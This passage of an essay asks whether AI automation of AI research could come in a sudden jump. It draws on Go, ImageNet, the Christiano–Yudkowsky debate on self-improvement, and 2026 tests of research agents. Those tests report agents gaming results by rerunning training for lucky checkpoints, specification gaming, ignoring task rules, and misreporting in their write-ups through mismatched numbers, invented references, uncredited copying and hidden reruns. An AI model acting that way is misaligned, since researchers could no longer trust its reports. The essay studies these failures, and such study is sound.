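# Could the automation of AI research arrive in a sudden catch-up jump?

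## Sudden catch-up in Go and image recognition

AI programs for a given task usually get somewhat better each year, but occasionally their performance rises suddenly. A catch-up jump is a sudden rise that occurs when researchers in one field first seriously apply a stronger method from elsewhere. The two standard examples are image recognition and the board game Go. A neural network called AlexNet won the main annual image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and in 2015 a program called AlphaGo beat a professional Go player, earlier than many specialists had expected.

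People still argue about these episodes because the automation of AI research might one day arrive in a similar jump. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing code and interpreting the results. A common measure of progress towards it is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate (50 or 80 per cent). A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

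### Measuring a jump in years

Whether a gain counts as sudden depends on the pace before it. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, therefore measures jumps in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the recipe. Fit a trend, usually a straight line or an exponential, to the data before the new point. Divide the new gain by the yearly rate of that trend. Then subtract the years that really passed:

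size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large. Because the method subtracts the time elapsed, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once has a jump of zero. The result also depends on which trend line is chosen, and with sparse or uneven data that choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

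Chess, which has good records, illustrates the method. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players determines the stronger one's chance of winning. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that the best chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. One jump stands out, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) dates to 2007 and estimates at a bit over five years of progress. The group's later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates it to 2008 and estimates it at four years.

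Part of even that smaller figure came from faster hardware. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to much faster computers. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, so the change of computers produced a gain equal to more than two years of normal progress.

### Go

Go is played by placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. Go therefore has something like 10 to the power 360 possible continuations and chess 10 to the power 123, too many for any program to search either game to the end. Chess programs instead look some way ahead and score the resulting position with a formula, which people wrote by hand for decades. This approach failed in Go because, according to the textbook *Learning to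 Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found good enough rules of thumb.

Programmers got further with Monte Carlo tree search, which does not need a formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position, counts the wins, and tries the moves that have done well so far more often. This brought Go programs to strong amateur level. Grace estimates that they improved steadily over three decades, by about one stone a year, with faster hardware accounting for around half of the gain. A stone is a unit of handicap, the head start given to the weaker player, and corresponds roughly to one amateur rank. Progress was uneven over shorter periods. In one series of challenge matches against young human players, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and over another three years it did not change.

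AlphaGo came from Google DeepMind. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain how they kept the tree search and put neural networks inside it. They borrowed the type of network from image recognition, and fed it the board as a 19 by 19 image. They built the system in stages:

1. They trained a "policy network" of 13 layers on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human would play. It was right 57.0 per cent of the time, where the best earlier result from other groups was 44.4 per cent.
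2. They let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. The new version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. With no search at all it also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11 per cent.
3. They trained a "value network" to look at a position and estimate who would win. Trained on human games, it memorised the outcomes. The team got round this with 30 million fresh positions, each from a different game of self-play.
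4. During play, the policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network cut it short by judging positions partway. The program averaged that judgement with the result of a quick playout, and this mixture beat versions with either ingredient alone.

On a single machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, spread over many machines, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, the first win by a program over a professional on the full board without a handicap. (Fan did win two of five informal games at a faster pace.)

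Stronger versions followed quickly. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero applied a single self-play method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Google DeepMind (2017) published approximate Elo ratings for the Go programs. Silver and colleagues treat a gap of 230 points, which gives the stronger player a 79 per cent chance of winning, as about one amateur rank. The last column below applies their conversion to DeepMind's ratings.

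| Program | Approximate Elo rating | Stones above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (leading earlier program) | 1,900 | – |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,100 | 5 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,700 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,800 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | over 5,000 | over 13 |

In a written debate in 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be mostly smooth, estimated how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued that the decisive advance in AI will be abrupt. Christiano put the version that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above the best programs of 2012, about four years earlier, and attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. By that measure AlphaGo was hardly ahead of schedule. But that version was a prototype, and Christiano thought it fairer to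 judge the method once it had matured. The best later system (his figures match AlphaGo Zero, though he called it AlphaZero) had gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He attributed about three of these to computing power and estimated the lead at five or six years.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit and wanted the calculation done in Elo instead. He asked what the history of chess would look like if someone plotted it in pawn handicaps, and argued that with enough hindsight a person can usually find some measure on which a surprise looks like ordinary progress. To him, the step from a good amateur to the top professionals in four years was enormous.

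Christiano answered that his "stone" was only a name for a fixed Elo gap, and that the trend line predated AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation in Elo. The final system was rated about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that was sixteen years of progress in five, which put it eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because self-play ratings exaggerate gaps at the top. That gave seven to nine years, but he finally settled on ten as his best guess. His estimate had doubled within one conversation, with no new data, and now matched AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. Yudkowsky was right to press the point, although the use of stones had not made the first estimate low.

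The trend before AlphaGo may also reflect only what small teams achieved on modest hardware. Grace notes that most earlier Go programs were the work of individuals, pairs or university groups. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two-core processors, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

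Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage noted in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo running on a single graphics processor rated only slightly above the best existing programs. Those programs were also improving. One from a team of one or two people at Facebook had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, reportedly helped by neural networks, had briefly ranked higher still. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and forecast superhuman play in four years, which was about a year off. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo arrived perhaps a few years earlier than the reported trend predicted, and that nobody knew whether it was early at all relative to a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

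That is a fair warning about the first version. It explains less about the later versions, because Christiano had already subtracted the effect of computing power and still had most of a decade left over.

### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students assembled and released in 2009. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that it drew little notice for its first couple of years; most researchers used far smaller sets of images and doubted that more would improve their algorithms. From 2010, teams competed in an annual contest to write programs that label ImageNet pictures. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses.

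In the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests, every team got at least a quarter of the pictures wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet and got about 15 per cent wrong, while conventional methods stayed at about 26 per cent, according to *The AlexNet Moment*, a book chapter on the episode. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives AlexNet's error as 15.3 per cent, while the group's study of the jump gives 16.4. Both figures are genuine, because the Toronto team submitted more than one version. The version with the lower error had also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest's set.

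The conventional entries relied on hand-designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and a learning algorithm then sorted the results. AlexNet learned its features from the pictures. Its design, the convolutional network, was an imported method, meaning a technique brought in from work on other problems. LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten characters, dates from 1998. The main change since then was that researchers could train a large one. Li's collection provided the examples, and graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once, provided the computing power at a price a university group could afford.

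AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's lead over the earlier trend in three ways, because a falling error rate has no single natural scale. Cutting the error rate from 50 per cent to 49 is surely easier than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1, though both remove one percentage point. AlexNet was three years ahead by the raw error rate, four by the logarithm of the error and six by its reciprocal (one divided by the error), all short of ten years. The contest was only two years old, however, and two years of results can hardly establish a trend, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The estimates are therefore better evidence that something unusual happened than of how unusual it was.

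As in Go, gains continued after the first success. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues reported a network with an error rate of 4.5 per cent, less than a third of AlexNet's.

### What the two cases share

In both fields, a strong method already existed, but little effort had gone into applying it there. Results were also easy to check. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer could score a hundred thousand guesses against the ImageNet labels without human review. A team could try an idea and soon know whether it had helped.

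Christiano attributes jumps like these to neglect. When few people and little money, computing power and data have been devoted to making AI good at a task, easy gains accumulate, and the first serious team to work on it gets years of them at once. Progress stays smooth when many capable teams are already working on the task, because one of them makes each gain as it becomes possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares a neglected field to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to have a sales department. When the company opens one, sales shoot up even though the products haven't improved.

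A neglected field in this sense is a lagging domain, one where AI performs well below the level existing methods would reach if people applied them with full effort. A domain isn't lagging just because AI is worse than humans at it. Go programs were far worse than professionals in 2005, but Go was not obviously lagging then, because the neural networks and processors that later closed the gap were not yet available. By 2014 they were available, so Go was obviously lagging.

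AlphaZero offers a rough check on the neglect explanation, since it applied one method to games with different histories. *Learning to Play* observes that its margin over the best existing program was larger in shogi than in chess, which had received far more work from programmers. The neglect explanation predicts this, but shogi is also the more complex game, which might account for the difference by itself. AlphaZero also won at chess without relying on brute force. It examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Even after decades of steady work on chess programs, there was evidently still room for an outside method to improve on them.

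Image recognition fits the explanation less neatly than Go does. Plenty of able people worked on computer vision before 2012, and several teams entered the contest each year. But they had neglected to train large neural networks on a very large set of pictures, because most of them did not expect it to work. A field with many researchers can therefore still neglect an approach that works if they are all pursuing others.

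Two cases are also weak evidence, especially since people remember them for being sudden. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, starting from about ninety that people had suggested as likely examples, a sample heavily biased towards finding them. Even so, when it summarized the search so far, it had confirmed only around five jumps of more than ten years' progress on measures that people cared about.

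## The argument that AI research could be next

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo because they wanted to know whether AI systems could become good at AI research as abruptly as they had become good at Go. They talked in an online chat room over several days in September 2021. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, joined in and spent much of her time working out where the other two disagreed.

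### A concession and a doubt

Christiano understood Yudkowsky to expect that AI systems would at first improve AI far more slowly than people do, then very quickly become capable of explosive self-improvement that would take less than a year. Christiano found this very surprising, but he granted that it would happen extremely fast "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero".

Later in the same conversation he described how that might happen. In the fastest scenario he had considered plausible, progress sped up only when AI systems overtook human researchers. He said progress could be even faster if self-improvement resembled playing Go, and that the effort behind it could grow from a few individuals to "google spending $10B" within a few years.

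Both remarks follow from his explanation of Go as a neglected field. If people had also neglected using AI to improve AI, the first serious attempt would produce a similar leap. Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed for this but that he did not consider it a key step. So the idea of a catch-up jump in AI research comes more from Christiano, who thought it unlikely, than from Yudkowsky, who expected an abrupt change for other reasons.

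Christiano doubted that the automation of AI research would arrive in a sudden jump. Big jumps are rare, and he thought they became much rarer as a technology grew important and turned into an industry. He expected companies to be spending enormous sums on automating AI research well before AI systems could do most of it. A newcomer would then have to compete with companies that had already learned a great deal, rather than with a few hobbyists.

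### Innovation and industry

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano were picturing advanced AI differently. He thought of it as an innovation, something that one group is the first to get working. Christiano thought of it as the output of an industry in which many firms compete, each improvement is small, and the total rises fairly predictably. Computer chips are the usual example of such an industry. Christiano agreed that this difference was a large part of their disagreement.

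He accepted that innovations happen but denied that they matter much when they first appear. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew in 1903, but people had to improve it a great deal before it was important, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. Cotra restated his point by saying that the first flight was a leap in how high a machine could fly, which hardly anyone was working on, but did nothing to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, which a great many people were working on.

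Christiano thought a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody notices it until it has overtaken the old one, but in a large field, people see its promise early and invest in it, and its steady improvement lets observers guess when it will take the lead. He thought deep learning had become this kind of large field by 2021. AlexNet had been a surprising prototype, but later advances came largely from building bigger models, and a clever new idea typically helped only as much as a modest increase in model size. A single project might still improve suddenly when somebody found a trick it had been missing, but the leading projects would not, because they had already found the easy tricks.

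Yudkowsky answered that a technology can have large effects even if earlier versions with nearly all the same parts had almost none. He argued that a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations is worth very little. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought it would be unsurprising if a "weird powerful prototype" could automate AI research when nobody had used its predecessors to do so because they were not good enough.

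Bitcoin is a poor example, since it had almost no users when it started in 2009 and took years to matter, much as Christiano would have predicted. Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor is better. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction dies out; if it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows. A tiny change to the reactor that raises this average from 0.999 to 1.001 therefore completely changes its behavior. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might work like this, with each improvement making possible either slightly less or slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

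Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI research has such a threshold. Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human species. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for being useful in that sense. Because AI developers constantly work towards usefulness, he argued, they should find moderately useful versions before very useful ones.

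Cotra framed the remaining disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano as a question about how long each AI system would need to improve itself explosively without human help. Both men thought that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, would never manage it. At some point the answer must change from never to some length of time. On Cotra's reading, Yudkowsky expected that first length of time to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then to shrink steadily. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

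A threshold like the reactor's could cause a jump even in a crowded field where every firm was trying its hardest. A catch-up jump requires neglect, so evidence that nobody has neglected AI research would weaken the case for a catch-up jump but not Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds.

### The argument in four premises

Neither man set out the case for a catch-up jump in full. It can be put in four premises:

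1. A field can jump when a strong general method reaches it after people have put little effort into applying such methods there.
2. AI systems are far worse at AI research than available or imminent methods could make them.
3. Nobody is already closing that gap in small steps.
4. Closing it would take AI systems from marginal to major help with AI research within months.

Together they imply that AI systems could become major contributors to AI research within months, once somebody seriously applies the right method.

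Christiano accepts premise 1, since he uses it to explain Go. Under premise 2, AI research is a lagging domain. The word "imminent" makes this premise easier to satisfy, because methods that don't exist yet can count. It also makes the premise harder to test, because anyone can claim that the missing method is a year away.

Premise 4 is about both how far the jump goes and how long it takes. Christiano observed that jumps in neglected areas usually end at a level that isn't very important, which is partly why so few people were working there. An AI system could therefore improve enormously at research and still be of little help to a researcher. The ten-billion-dollar build-up he imagined also took a few years, not months. Go gives some support for a shorter period, since AlphaGo gained about three stones in the five months between beating Fan Hui and playing Lee Sedol, but its developers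 had already done the slower work of building the first version.

Christiano's doubt about industries contradicts premise 3. If many capable teams are working to automate AI research, no backlog of easy gains builds up. Progress could still be fast, and AI systems today could still be much worse at research than current methods allow. The laboratories might close that gap over three years in a dozen ordinary steps.

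In 2021 this was partly a forecast. Christiano guessed that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he imagined that this would eventually reach trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped to a trillion dollars in a single year after totalling only $100 billion in all previous years. He also thought an explosive change very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or for some reason could not, and then one day became willing. In both cases, as in Go, people would put in little effort for a long time and then a lot all at once.

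So the size of the AI industry does not by itself refute premise 3. The relevant measure is how much of the laboratories' effort goes into making AI systems good at AI research in particular. Christiano had made the same point about Go. Companies had long spent heavily on better software, but this was little guide to how easily Go programs could improve, because hardly any of the money went into Go.

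Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, had a different objection. He expected AI to speed up its own development anyway, as better AI helps people produce better chips and software. A very large leap from a single new algorithm at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle", which he thought made the scenario less probable. Rob Bensinger, whose view was closer to Yudkowsky's, had asked why the history of ships and bridges should be evidence about whether an efficient algorithm for scientific reasoning exists. Shulman replied that in the history of technology, including computer science, one idea seldom outweighs all the small ones when there are thousands or millions of contributors.

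His reasoning is sound for fields with many contributors, but it makes jumps seem too unlikely in neglected fields, because that is where they tend to happen. So how well the reasoning applies to AI research again depends on whether AI research is neglected.

Christiano thought an abrupt transition was possible. In later comments he gave about a 30 per cent chance that the world economy would double within one year before it had completed a doubling over four years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of the more extreme kind of change that Yudkowsky had in mind. These odds cover abrupt transitions from any cause, so his odds for a catch-up jump in AI research were presumably lower.

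### Four things that can jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about a recent example, OpenAI's code-writing system Codex. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but said it was still not useful. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky was talking about Codex's abilities and Christiano about its practical value.

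A "jump" in AI research can mean a sudden rise in any of four things:

- **Measured ability:** how well AI systems do on tests of research work.
- **Usefulness to researchers:** how much effort people save by handing work to AI systems.
- **The pace of AI progress:** how fast people and AI systems together improve AI.
- **What outsiders can see:** how good AI systems look to people who know only what the laboratories release or publish.

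In a hypothetical laboratory, an AI system passes 20 of the 100 research tasks on an internal test. Researchers give it small chores, and the laboratory's models improve at a steady rate. One month, a new training method raises the score to 60. Checking an answer still takes as long as doing the task by hand, so the researchers give the system no more work than before, and the jump in measured ability doesn't make later models improve any faster. The laboratory tells nobody about the new score.

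In another version of the story, the score rises only from 20 to 22, but the system has learned to flag the answers it probably got wrong. The researchers can trust the rest, so they start giving it several times as much work. The system's usefulness has jumped, but their models improve no faster because the experiments were already waiting in a queue for computing power.

Or the laboratory might open a large new data centre while the AI system stays the same. The queue for computing power would disappear, and the laboratory's models would improve twice as fast from then on. The AI system would not have caused this jump in the pace of progress.

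In the last version, only the public sees a jump. Inside the laboratory, the score rises by ten points every three months, and the researchers rely on the system a little more each time. After a year the laboratory releases the system, and the public, which has heard nothing since the score was 20, learns that it is now 60.

Christiano recognised this last possibility. He said a company might put twenty person-years of work into a project before announcing it, so outsiders would see a sudden leap even though the company had seen ordinary progress. He thought such surprises were already becoming less common.

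The pace of progress is the hardest of the four to observe. Christiano wanted to count only improvements in the whole field's output, after accounting for every delay that slows research in practice. A tool that doubles the speed of programming does not double the pace if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure this, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of it would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would be interesting but not obviously relevant.

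The evidence from Go and ImageNet is about measured ability, but the conclusion of the four-premise argument is about usefulness. The difference hardly matters in Go, because a Go program is meant to win games and its rating measures how well it does that. But a researcher who gives a task to an AI system also has to explain the task, check the result and fix any mistakes, and a test score may not reflect any of that work.

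## Whether AI research is a lagging domain

Premise 2 of the argument is that AI systems are far worse at AI research than available or imminent methods could make them. In experiments in 2026, AI systems did a lot of poor research, but this does not establish the premise. A field can lag in three ways, and only one of them could lead to a sudden jump.

### Three ways to lag

AI may lag behind human experts in a field. It may lag behind its own performance in other fields, as when a model that solves very hard mathematics problems writes weak research papers. Or it may lag behind what the available methods could achieve, as Go programs did by 2014.

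Board games show that a domain can lag in one sense but not in another. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, while Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. Go was therefore behind both human experts and chess, but not yet behind what the available methods could achieve. By 2017 chess programs had played better than any human for years, but AlphaZero's win showed that they were still behind what the available methods could achieve.

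A catch-up jump can be no larger than the backlog of gains that existing methods could still produce. If AI is at level P in a field and existing methods could bring it to level M, applying them can raise it by at most M − P. This limit doesn't depend on the level of human experts or on the level AI has reached in other fields. Success in another field shows that a strong method exists, but the method may not transfer, so that success is at best a clue to the size of the backlog.

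M is hard to measure because nobody knows what full effort would achieve until somebody makes that effort. Comparing an AI system with an expert is easier.

### Behind the experts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has a test called InnovationEval of whether AI systems can invent a training technique as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

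Epoch used two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each worked as an agent, meaning that it could write and run programs and act on the results over many steps. Epoch cut the agents off from the internet and gave each of them 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 125 graphics processors for a day. They had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch stated any improvement as a share of SDPO's:

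share of gains = (agent's score − existing method's score) ÷ (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol reached 35 per cent on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods from memory, but its version made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's share fell to 15 per cent.

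The illegitimate part came from luck. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

Matching one published technique is a harsh standard. Researchers try many ideas that fail and are never published, so a human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have missed SDPO. But in some of Epoch's further runs, the models probably didn't need to discover SDPO themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the test, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several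 disappointing experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve, but researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for graphics processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference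 submission.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall grades were clear rejections. The agents had started well, proposing directions much like those the original authors had taken. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what went wrong later.

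The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, some synthetic or picked by hand, and quickly decided that the ideas were false. Within ten hours they dropped their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed course after that. They presented the negative results as findings, although the experiments were too small to support those conclusions.

The agents were also warned about many of the faults that the human graders later found. As instructed, they sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The reviews raised those faults, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text. They ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length, and they finished hours early with more than half of their model budget unspent.

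There were only two cases, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have disliked a different one. Two of the project's leaders admit in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for taking one side in the debate about self-improving AI. Such bias could cause a borderline paper to fail, but it is a poor explanation for these grades because the agents' own AI reviewers had found many of the same faults.

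The team could not agree on what went wrong. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had settled on a view early and could no longer use criticism.

### Papers that look better than they are

If AI research means producing manuscripts, agents are already close to human researchers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. In this set-up, called ResearchArena, the agents were given only short guidelines and chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and revised their drafts, at a cost of about $9 per paper.

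An automatic reviewer from Stanford then scored the manuscripts out of 10. The papers from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 5.45. Human submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference, averaged 5.42 in 2025 on the same scale. But the reviewer's scores barely separate good papers from bad. The gap between accepted and rejected ICLR papers was only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points when humans reviewed them.

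Zhang and colleagues therefore had the three agents review every paper again, this time with access to the code and experimental records, and also checked each paper themselves.

| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and records | Papers with numbers that did not match the records | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
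| Kimi Code (Moonshot AI) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Codex was the most honest of the three agents, but its experiments were mostly too small to show much. In other papers, the agent left out parts of an experiment it had planned.

A bigger experiment later in the year produced more favourable scores. alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss new papers, ran it from 19 August to 12 November 2026. Thirty-five laboratories set only the general topics and budgets, while nearly 1,000 agents formed hypotheses, ran computational experiments, criticised one another's work in 229 chat rooms and published 936 papers with code and data. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The Russian news article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports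 that two AI judges compared 202 of these papers with recent papers by people, without being told which were which.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found about rigour. The alphaXiv agents did scrutinise one another more, and their reviewers sometimes reran the experiments. But *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news article in Báo Mới about the same experiment, reports that rerunning the code to check important review comments reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The organisers' account has not been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

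AI judges also give AI papers generous marks. In one case that *RECLAIM* (2026) cites, AI reviewers gave a set of machine-written papers 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another, the share of machine-written papers judged comparable to human work rose from about 14 to 82 per cent when a different model did the judging. The nine-out-of-ten marks for rigour therefore deserve little trust. The marks for novelty and significance are more believable because the judges preferred the human papers there, although the differences are small. The organisers noticed the same weakness in the agents' work, which kept to familiar topics and often made small variations on existing tests.

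### Engineering and open-ended research

The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at only part of the job. They did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code, getting it to run and managing the experiments.

Other engineering tests give similar results. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the released code of published papers and recover the results. *RECLAIM* reports that recent models do this so well that the test is no longer very useful. PaperBench is harder because agents must replicate 20 papers without the original code. The best agent in early 2025 scored 21 per cent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on a smaller set of papers, the agent scored 27 per cent and human researchers scored 41 per cent.

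Those agents are long out of date. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), Codex rebuilt four papers on machine learning for scientific problems, again without the original code. It did so three times per paper and matched every recorded target in all twelve runs. (For one paper the number of targets ranged from 8 to 25 between runs, so "every target" is a looser standard than it sounds.)

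Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard with as few resources as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on a version where the goal was to get the model's prediction error below a set value in the fewest training steps. The winning changes were adjustments to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model during training. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the cases where agents reportedly beat a human baseline.

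A similar contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The record for reaching 94 per cent accuracy on a single processor stood at 1.98 seconds. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 beat that record, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Of the three models, Fable 5 also did the most specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose.

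It is easy to read too much into these contests. In April, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, said it likes the NanoGPT speedrun because its public history of human records makes comparison possible. In a July note, however, METR warned that most tests of this kind have no human baseline, or one covering only 8 or 40 hours of work, and that the problems often differ from research on the most advanced models.

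Fable 5 set a record on CIFAR-10 and achieved nothing in InnovationEval. Both tasks have a numerical score, so that alone can't explain the difference. A CIFAR-10 attempt takes about two seconds, so an agent can try a great many ideas and keep what works. A post-training run takes far longer, and chance can hide whether an idea helped, so the agent has to choose its experiments carefully and decide what a disappointing result means. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that does work because its first experiments went badly.

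Engineering and open-ended research are thus two ends of a range. Speedruns are at one end, since attempts take few resources and a computer can check the result. The shadow evaluations are at the other, since the agent must decide what would answer the question. InnovationEval is in between. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, which seems to contradict Kirgis and colleagues on engineering. But making an idea work is different from making code run, and it takes some of the same judgement as choosing the idea.

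Agents' performance relative to human experts also depends on how much time both have. In tests with models from 2024 and 2025, agents did better when time was short and worse when it was long, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 AI research tasks, gave a similar result. Models showed promise on tasks that depended mainly on code. They did worse at designing algorithms and at decisions with long-term consequences, where they didn't wait long enough and managed computing resources badly.

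It makes sense to treat engineering and open-ended research as separate domains when assessing whether a jump could happen. An average over both could rise steadily because of gains in engineering alone, while open-ended research did not improve. A later jump in open-ended research would then surprise anyone who had watched only the average.

### Behind mathematics

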